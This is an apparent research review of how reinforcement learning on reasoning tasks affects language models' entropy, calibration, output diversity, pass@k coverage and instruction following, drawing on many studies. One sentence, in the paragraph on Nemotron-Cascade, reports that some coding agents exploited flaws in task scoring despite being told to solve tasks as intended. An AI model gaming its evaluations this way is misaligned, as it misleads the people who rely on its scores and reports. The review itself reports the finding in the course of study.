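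Calibration was worse when the model lost more entropy. Jin and colleagues trained four versions of the model: one with a penalty on entropy, one with no adjustment, and two with entropy bonuses of different sizes. The version with the penalty had the lowest entropy and the worst calibration, and the one with the larger bonus had the highest entropy and the best calibration. Because they changed only the entropy term, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across unrelated models would be. But the experiment covers only one way of changing entropy, and its calibration test doesn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

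Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became more confident, and its confidence differed less between right and wrong answers. Its responses became more probable even when Jin and colleagues trained it only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, although this training should make sampled responses less probable. Rewarding correct answers therefore can't be the only source of overconfidence.

This is a problem for anyone who wants the model to indicate uncertainty. For example, software that flags low-probability answers would catch fewer wrong ones after heavy training. The model might still say that it is unsure when asked, since token probabilities and verbal statements are separate measures.

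### Does low entropy spread to other prompts?

Hao and colleagues found that entropy fell along very similar curves on four maths benchmarks that were not in the training data.

There is less evidence for tasks unlike those used in training. Jin and colleagues measured how uncertain their maths-trained models were when predicting the words of the prompts. For both Qwen and Llama, this uncertainty fell on competition maths problems and, by a smaller amount, on IF-Eval's instructions. However, this measures the models' predictions of the user's text, not the variety of their own answers.

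*Omni-Thinker* (2025) tested this more directly by training a model on one type of task and then measuring its entropy on the others. Training on maths or coding lowered entropy on every task, including creative writing, whereas training on creative writing raised it. Whether entropy rose or fell depended mainly on the training task, and little on how similar that task was to the one being measured.

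Entropy can still fall when a model trains on creative writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a judge scored the model's stories against a fixed list of criteria. Entropy declined steadily, and the stories became more repetitive and occasionally contained stray non-English tokens. When the criteria changed during training and the judge compared stories in pairs, the final entropy was 93% of its starting value. How the reward works can therefore affect entropy as much as the subject does.

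These measurements suggest that a model trained hard on maths will probably also write less randomly on other tasks. The size of the drop probably depends on the model and the task, and lower entropy may have different effects outside maths. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, higher entropy before RL was associated with more exploration on geometry problems, but not on problems outside the training domain.

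### Why entropy is a poor measure of variety

Policy entropy counts every choice of token alike, so a policy with higher entropy can use fewer methods to solve a problem. Imagine two policies that each write 100-token solutions to a quadratic equation. The first always factors, but at ten points it chooses at random between two synonyms. It can write 1,024 different texts, and its average entropy is 0.069 nats per token. The second chooses at random between factoring and the quadratic formula with its first token, and that choice determines the rest of the text. It can write only two texts, and its average entropy is 0.0069 nats per token, a tenth of the first policy's, although it uses twice as many methods.

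Some common measures of diversity have the same weakness. Jin and colleagues counted the distinct short word sequences across a model's responses. This count followed entropy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen, but the policy with the synonyms would also score as more diverse on it.

The pass@64 scores come closer to measuring useful variety. Four of Jin and colleagues' runs with Qwen ended with entropy below 0.02 and scored between 67.7% and 71.3%. Ten runs ended above 0.1 and scored between 72.0% and 75.8%, with no clear trend between 0.12 and 0.88. Near-total collapse seems to lose some solutions, but beyond a modest level, extra randomness didn't raise the scores. These differences are small and should be read with caution. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem in either moves the average by 0.7 points.

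At the other extreme, *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often raised entropy so much that the model wrote incoherent text. Such a policy is extremely varied as measured by entropy. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) accordingly treats entropy in successful solutions as productive and entropy in failed ones as noise.

Entropy is also a poor measure of whether a model follows instructions, because it measures how much responses vary for one prompt, not how they differ between prompts. Suppose a model solves quadratic equations by factoring 99% of the time by default, and uses the quadratic formula 99% of the time when asked. The choice of method has an entropy of about 0.06 nats in both cases, even though the instruction usually changes the method.

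## How much variety is lost, and how much of the loss comes from RL?

Token-level entropy is a poor guide to variety, so researchers also sample many full answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. Answers from post-trained models usually vary much less than those from their base models. It is harder to tell whether RL is the cause, because developers usually run SFT, and often DPO, before it.

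### Why people first blamed RLHF

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus described a loss of variety in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When janus asked the model whether bugs are real, it replied almost every time that there was no one answer. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly. Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, so some other kind of fine-tuning must have reduced the variety.

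Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. The RLHF summaries used fewer distinct word sequences and were closer to each other in meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, although the measures may not suit such long outputs. Increasing β reduced variety further, even though a larger β should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model.

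This was good evidence that RLHF can reduce variety relative to SFT. But Kirk and colleagues did not include the base model, so they could not measure how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of generated texts after each training stage, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

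### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by stage. It studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of training. The study covers 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions. Each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

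All the models start from the same base. The Think line goes through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The Instruct line continues from Think's SFT checkpoint with about 2.2 million examples that come from a wider range of sources and leave out the reasoning, then goes through its own DPO and RL. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL.

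To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and used a sentence-embedding model to turn each final answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Semantic variety is then

D = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

D is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same to the embedding model. Averaged over the tasks, it was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety:

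| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct row, the SFT stage is a second round of SFT. It started from a model that had lost 62% of the base model's variety and ended with one that had lost 38%, so SFT can restore variety as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources matters, because a model that imitates only two teachers learns a narrow range of answers. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and no run changed only the number of teachers. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with heavy RL, which may have caused some of the variety loss in Think's SFT stage.

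The models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On a story-writing task, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers among the 16 stories, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. (The score would be 2 if the 16 split evenly between two unrelated ideas, and 1.75 if they split 12 to 4.)

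The written reasoning before each answer doesn't seem to be what makes the answers alike. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly, variety stayed about the same on most tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, but variety did rise in their results for summaries. On Reddit posts, D doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, although the summaries also got much worse.

### Where RL does remove variety

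RL has a small effect on average, but it caused a large loss of variety on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DPO raised the Instruct model's D on this task from 0.105 to 0.141, and RL then cut it to 0.078. The drop during RL equals 37% of the base model's variety, or 45% of what the model had just before RL. No other task in the Think or Instruct line lost as much at the RL stage. GSM8K is also close to the kind of training at issue here, since each problem has one checkable answer.

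The 93% for RL-Zero also needs some qualification. Three of the six models lost between 44% and 51% of their variety on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. RL also changed the models little on some tasks, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. Their accuracy on GSM8K, for example, ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

After a longer run on code, one RL-Zero model's single-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and D rose slightly from 0.41 to 0.44. A large gain in reward therefore doesn't always reduce overall variety.

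The order of the stages also matters, because RL came last in the Think line, when there was little variety left to lose. The study shows that RL was not the main cause of lost variety in Olmo 3, but not how much variety the same RL would remove if the starting model were more varied and RL also improved the model a lot.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer correct answers?

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied, because wrong answers usually differ from right ones and from each other. Few users would miss that variety. To separate this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated D twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all answers and once for only the correct ones.

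On GSM8K, D fell by 0.094 across all answers between the base model and the finished Instruct model. Among correct answers it fell by 0.061, which is 65% as much. The same calculation for all six tasks gives:

| Task | D for all answers, base → Instruct | D for correct answers, base → Instruct | Second fall as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
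| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was in wrong programs. On IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy an instruction, the correct answers also became much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares for IFEval and maths, and the 38% they give for MBPP doesn't match their measurements for that task. The shares are approximate because the second column includes only prompts that the model answered correctly at least twice, so the base model's figures come from fewer and probably easier problems.

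The same method shows that removing mistakes explains almost none of the large RL loss on GSM8K. RL made correct solutions more alike. D fell by 0.063 both among all answers and among correct ones, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%.

### Does RL reduce the number of problems a model can solve?

Two models can give equally varied answers and still differ in which problems they can solve. Pass@k measures this, because a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 30% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. After RL it solves the first half 90% of the time and the second half never:

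| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL has nearly tripled the accuracy of a single attempt, yet anyone who can afford seven attempts is better off with the original model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their RL-trained versions on maths problems, and ran similar tests on code and on maths with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from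 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

A base model could sometimes guess the right number when given hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The same was true of five out of six problems on AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the crossover also appears on code, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

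Low entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the RL they studied gave models no new reasoning abilities. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that its RL-trained version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, although this test used only two problems. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained with the methods of early 2025, and leave open whether much more RL would change the result.

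A failure at k = 256 doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Such rare successes are of little use to someone who needs an answer now, but a different prompt or later training might make them common.

### How learning one problem can hurt another

The optimal-policy formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't explain why training on one problem would make another harder to solve. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, start from the fact that all problems share the same weights. Suppose the algorithm makes a small update using response y to problem x. To a first approximation, the log-probability of response y′ to another problem x′ changes by

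Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · K · A

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. Reinforcing y makes y′ more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative, even when y′ is a correct answer to x′. Nguyen and colleagues call the negative case *negative interference*.

With invented values of η = 0.01, K = −0.5 and A = 1.73, one update lowers the log-probability of y′ by about 0.009. If K stays the same for 300 updates, the probability of a correct solution falls from 4% to 0.3%, and the share of groups of 16 rollouts that contain it falls from 48% to 5%. RL can reinforce only what the policy samples, so by then it has few chances to make the solution more likely again. Most of the positive examples often come from problems that the model already solves, and the model falls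 further behind on the others.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models trained on about 40,000 maths problems. They saved correct solutions from the base model and tracked their probability during training. That probability fell steadily, and after about 300 steps average pass@256 on four benchmarks dropped below the base model's. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger falls in this probability were associated with larger falls in pass@128.

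The mechanism is sound, but these measurements don't show how much of the loss it causes. The probability of a saved solution also falls if the trained model solves the same problem in different words. Both quantities also declined during training, so checkpoints further apart would tend to show a larger fall in each, even if neither caused the other.

### Evidence that coverage can grow

Nguyen and colleagues mention a competing explanation by Liu and colleagues, who attribute the loss of coverage to too little RL and to base models that pre-training has made too specialized. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes that the base model sets the limit, and argues for a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems.

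Some of the Olmo 3 results support the same conclusion. On MATH-Geometry, the base model's pass@16 was 50.3%, and the six RL-Zero models scored between 51.6% and 57.8%. On HumanEval, pass@16 was 14% for the base model, 27% after the ordinary RL run on code and 90% after a longer run. But the base model could already solve 54% of the MBPP programming tasks in 16 attempts, and the longer run barely changed that figure. Much of the HumanEval gain may therefore come from learning to present code in a form that the tests accept.

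Most of the maths runs by Jin and colleagues also raised pass@64 above its starting level. These results conflict less with those of Yue and colleagues than they seem to, because a trained model can be ahead of its starting model at 16 or 64 attempts and behind it at 256. They do show that the loss from RL varies with the training run, the benchmark and the number of attempts.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, can increase coverage by teaching the model to solve new problems, even while it makes the model's answers more alike. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested. Think's SFT stage, which was also distillation, removed 62% of semantic variety on average but raised pass@16 on MATH-Geometry from 50.3% to 59.5%.

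### Counting distinct correct solutions

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of problems where a program can identify which solution a model gave. It covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python code, algebra and planning with limited ingredients. The program checks whether an answer is correct and, if so, assigns it to a *solution mode*. Depending on the task, two modes are two different valid answers or two different routes to the same answer. Rewording a solution doesn't create a new mode, whereas an embedding model may treat two proofs as different because one is longer, or as similar because they share vocabulary.

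Simply counting the modes in a sample would favour accurate models. Suppose one policy is right 10% of the time and divides its correct answers equally among four modes, while another is always right but uses only one mode. In eight attempts, the first finds 0.73 modes on average and the second finds 1. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead calculate

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that belong to mode c. PCMD (pairwise correct-mode diversity) is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different modes. It is 0.75 for the first policy and 0 for the second. A 50/50 split between two modes gives 0.5, and a 90/10 split gives 0.18.

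They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL algorithms on each of the five kinds of problem, using five random seeds for each combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. This experiment is the clearest evidence that RL itself narrows the range of correct solutions, because it compares the same model before and after RL and the measure excludes wrong answers.

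d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven hosted frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the three easiest levels these models were right 99.1% of the time, with an average PCMD of 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.57, but it answered only 27% of its prompts. The frontier models are plainly narrow on these tasks. The comparison can't show how much of that comes from RL, because there are no measurements from earlier in their training.

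### The cost of wanting a different answer

The loss of variety may not matter to someone who needs one correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, on GSM8K. Voting raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, to 80%, and Think's by only 0.4 points. But Think was already at 93%, so it was more accurate with or without voting.

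If training cuts the share of a model's answers that use an alternative method from 10% to 1%, a user who wants that method needs a hundred attempts on average to see it, instead of ten. For even rarer methods, resampling becomes impractical. Given eight tries at each of 128 graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right all 1,024 times but found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. When d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers to each of a smaller set of problems, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number available. The Python problems had several hundred solutions each on average, and the model found between one and four.

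d'Aliberti and colleagues had models generate eight answers to a problem, then removed one option, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the eight still worked. Models they had trained to retain more modes were more likely to have a usable answer left.

Raising the sampling temperature helps only to a limited extent. In janus's tests, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to text-davinci-002's answers about bugs, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense. d'Aliberti and colleagues found more solutions at higher temperatures, though accuracy sometimes fell. Combining answers from two different models also helped, because the models tended to converge on different solutions.

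A different prompt can sometimes restore variety. Text-davinci-002, which had favoured 97 under another prompt, produced a fairly even spread of random numbers when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter.

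## Do models trained hard on reasoning follow instructions less well?

Changing the prompt can bring back a rare answer only if the model still follows instructions. Researchers usually test this with instructions that a program can check. The standard benchmark, IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023), has 541 prompts with requirements such as avoiding a certain word or answering entirely in capital letters.

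Reasoning models often do worse on it than the chat models they come from. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, compared three pairs:

| Chat model | IFEval | Reasoning model built from it | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0% | s1-32B | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0% | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1% |

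RL did not cause these large drops, because all three reasoning models were trained by SFT alone, on solutions written by other models.

### Maths problems with extra instructions

IFEval's prompts are mostly not maths problems, so a model specialised in maths might do badly on them for reasons unrelated to following instructions. Fu and colleagues therefore built MathIF, which adds instructions to 420 maths problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the AIME competition. The instructions use 15 constraints, which cover length, language and keywords, formatting, and how the response must begin or end. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three.

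If a problem has n constraints, and I(C_i) is 1 when the response satisfies constraint i and 0 otherwise, then

hard accuracy = I(C_1) × … × I(C_n)

soft accuracy = (I(C_1) + … + I(C_n)) / n

A response that meets two of three constraints gets a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 0.67. Neither measure depends on whether the maths is right.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on maths problems with added constraints on the response. The model that followed the constraints best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all of them on 50.71% of the problems and an average of 67.06% of them per problem. It satisfied every constraint on 71% of the GSM8K problems but on only 20% of the AIME problems. Adding the constraints also led 21 of the 23 models to solve fewer problems correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.9% to 31.7%, while Qwen3-32B fell only from 72.6% to 70.0%.

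The ranking is weak evidence about the effect of RL, because the models differ in too many other ways. QwQ-32B scored 40.2% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 15.5%, though both had extensive RL. Open-Reasoner-Zero went straight from a base model to RL on reasoning, without a stage that taught it to follow instructions, so its low score is not evidence that it lost any ability to do so. MathIF's scores also count responses that satisfy a constraint by accident, such as those that happen to contain no commas.

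### Imitation does more damage than RL

Fu and colleagues also ran their own training, which is better evidence. They started from four Qwen2.5 base models and used a set of about 40,000 maths problems. For SFT, the models imitated 18,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Hard accuracy on MathIF changed as follows:

| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only |
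|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

Every trained model in the table scores below its starting point, and Fu and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning weakens instruction following. The evidence for RL is weaker than this suggests. After RL alone, the four models' scores fell by 2, 23, 4 and 8 problems out of 420. At scores near 10%, sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, or six problems, so only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly larger than chance would produce. That drop nearly disappeared (the score was 14.5%) when the reward included a small bonus for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, although the gain in maths was also smaller. RL after SFT changed scores by at most three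 problems, but SFT may already have lowered them so much that they had little room to fall further.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran the same kind of comparison on a model that could already follow instructions fairly well. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. The first learned to imitate correct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its long reasoning mode on, and the second learned from correct solutions written with that mode off. The third was trained with RL that rewarded correct answers.

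| Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.0% | 69.2% |
| SFT, reasoning mode on | 52.0% | 42.3% |
| SFT, reasoning mode off | 16.0% | 41.4% |
| RL | 55.7% | 70.0% |

RL produced the largest gain in maths and did not change the IFEval score. SFT lowered that score by about 27 points, whether or not the training solutions came from the long reasoning mode, and even when the model hardly improved on AIME. So neither long reasoning nor skill at maths can explain the drop. Huan and colleagues also found that SFT moved the model's next-token probabilities much further from the base model's than RL did, on maths and on other tasks. This fits the idea that imitating another model's text overwrites more of the base model than RL does.

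A larger run gives the same result. For *Magistral* (2025), Mistral took a finished chat model, Mistral Medium 3, and trained it with RL on maths and code. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, and IFEval went from 86.8% to 87.4%. This case is useful because the model already followed instructions well, so its IFEval score had plenty of room to fall. Besides rewarding correct answers, Mistral penalized overlong responses, and it used its own corrected version of IFEval. IFEval scores also barely changed in *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting under RL. Huan and colleagues and *Magistral* report scores only from before and after training, so a temporary dip during training would not show up.

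*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on training models with RL in one domain after another, argues that a model keeps producing old behaviour that still earns reward because in RL it learns from its own responses. Forgetting becomes likely when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, such as a reward for brevity after one for detailed steps. A reward for correct maths answers rarely conflicts with a request to avoid commas, but rewards for correctness can conflict with other instructions. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some coding agents exploited flaws in a task's scoring even after the prompt told them to solve the task as intended.

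### Long reasoning gets in the way

Some of the low scores come from how long a model reasons before answering, regardless of how it was trained. Fu and colleagues sorted three models' responses by the length of the reasoning and found that compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Hard problems get longer reasoning, so this could reflect difficulty. In a second test, they kept the GSM8K problems the same and added the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. The weights were also the same throughout, so the extra reasoning must have caused the drop.

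Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) supports this with tests of 15 models. Asking a model to reason step by step could lower its compliance, and while it wrote its answer it paid less attention to the part of the prompt that contained the constraints. ("Attention" here is a measurable quantity inside the network, the weight it gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one.)

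If distance is the problem, repeating the instruction just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues tried this on three models, with these results for two of them:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% → 21.7% | 31.7% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% → 59.3% | 70.0% → 63.8% |

Qwen3-32B could evidently follow many of the instructions it had failed to follow, so much of its failure came from a changed default rather than a lost ability. For this model, the gain in compliance seems to outweigh the loss of correct answers. If compliance and correctness are unrelated, the share of its responses that achieve both rises from about 31% to 38%. For the small model, that share falls slightly.

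Long reasoning does not have to reduce compliance. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that NVIDIA trained with RL to follow instructions while reasoning. The model followed instructions better with reasoning than without it.

### One small model through three rounds of training

MathIF's results include a family of models that appears to isolate the effect of the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, confirm how the models are related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Further RL on about 40,000 maths problems turned it into DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained DeepScaleR for another 700 steps on prompts that ended with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with the reward

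r = 1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that uses 2,000 tokens when the prompt asked for 1,000 scores 0.7. Training with this reward produced L1-Exact. Another 120 training steps, with a reward that treated the requested length as a maximum, produced L1-Max.

| Model | Hard accuracy | GSM8K problems (of 90) | Other problems (of 330) |
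|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14% | 29 | 43 |
| DeepScaleR | 14.52% | 24 | 37 |
| L1-Exact | 19.76% | 25 | 58 |
| L1-Max | 19.76% | 22 | 61 |

DeepScaleR's results are only weak evidence that RL on correctness alone reduces compliance, because its loss of 11 problems is well within chance. The L1 models, which were also rewarded for following length instructions, complied on 22 more problems than DeepScaleR. This difference is more substantial, but it has at least three possible explanations. The L1 models may have learned to pay more attention to instructions in general. They may have improved only on length constraints, which MathIF includes. Or they may comply more because they reason more briefly, since Aggarwal and Welleck limited responses to 4,000 tokens during training, compared with 24,000 for DeepScaleR.

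The results by problem difficulty favour shorter reasoning as the explanation for the L1 models' advantage over DeepScaleR. The L1 models did no better on the easy GSM8K problems. Their whole advantage came from the harder problems, where an unrestricted model reasons longest. A general improvement in following instructions, or in meeting word limits, should have helped on easy problems too.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with RL, rewarding only correct answers and varying only the maximum response length. Responses that exceeded the limit earned no reward.

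| Maximum length in training | Hard accuracy on MathIF | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

With the shortest limit, the model complied almost as often as L1, even though it got no reward for obeying instructions. With the longest, it complied about as often as DeepScaleR. The run with L1's limit of 4,000 tokens still scored nearly three points below L1, so the length reward may have helped, though perhaps also by making responses even shorter. A fair test would apply MathIF to a version of DeepScaleR that Aggarwal and Welleck trained with the 4,000-token limit but without the length reward.

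### A higher average, but fewer instructions ever followed

Average compliance can hide a loss. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two base models with RL on 7,500 maths problems and sampled 32 responses to each prompt in IFEval and in IFBench, a newer benchmark of the same kind. They recorded both the average success rate and the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts. The changes, in percentage points, were:

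| Model and benchmark | Average success | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern within maths, where RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@k. Here it affects a task that the reward never measured. Prompts with mixed results moved toward always succeeding or always failing, so retrying an instruction in the failing group helps little.

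Wei and colleagues did only one training run per setting, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the pattern held in all four comparisons. They did not test whether rewording the failed prompts would help.

### Does being right compete with obeying?

Few of the reasoning models' responses are both correct and compliant with instructions, which Fu and colleagues cite as part of their evidence that the models often sacrifice one goal for the other. Low scores on each goal would produce the same result without any trade-off. If a model is correct 32% of the time and compliant 17% of the time, and the two are unrelated, about 5% of its responses will be both.

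Wei and colleagues' results make it possible to check this. They tested three versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on 290 problems from MathIF, with 16 responses to each. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share expected if the goals are unrelated:

| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct | Follows instructions | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| After RL on maths | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
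| After RL on instructions | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |

The last two columns nearly match in the first two rows, and the shortfall after RL on instructions is small. Correct responses were therefore about as likely to comply as wrong ones. Easy problems could hide some competition between the two goals, because they make both easier. Still, RL on maths raised this model's accuracy by 11 points and left its compliance on MathIF unchanged. Overall, the evidence does not support a general rule that improving reasoning through RL makes models follow instructions less well.

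### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Models are much worse at following instructions about the reasoning that comes before the answer. Users might give such instructions so that they can, for example, read the reasoning in their own language or check its steps with a program. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions in maths, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions, such as to reason in a given language, use only capital letters or stay under a word limit.

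On average, 15.6% of the reasoning complied. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, reached 25.0%. When Kwon and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning in the answer instead, under the same instructions, average compliance rose to 57.3%. The models could often follow the instructions, but they did so much less often in the part of the output where they normally reason. The gap depended on the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but none of the six models ever reasoned entirely in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format.

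Kwon and colleagues suggest that RL with verifiable rewards may be responsible for weak compliance with instructions about the reasoning, because it puts little weight on how the reasoning is written. Their tests cannot establish that, since they did not compare models from before and after RL. Wei and colleagues made that comparison for one model on problems from ReasonIF, and found that compliance was 23.9% before RL on maths and 23.5% after it. The model's ability to control its reasoning was already weak before RL, and rewarding correct answers neither removed nor improved it.

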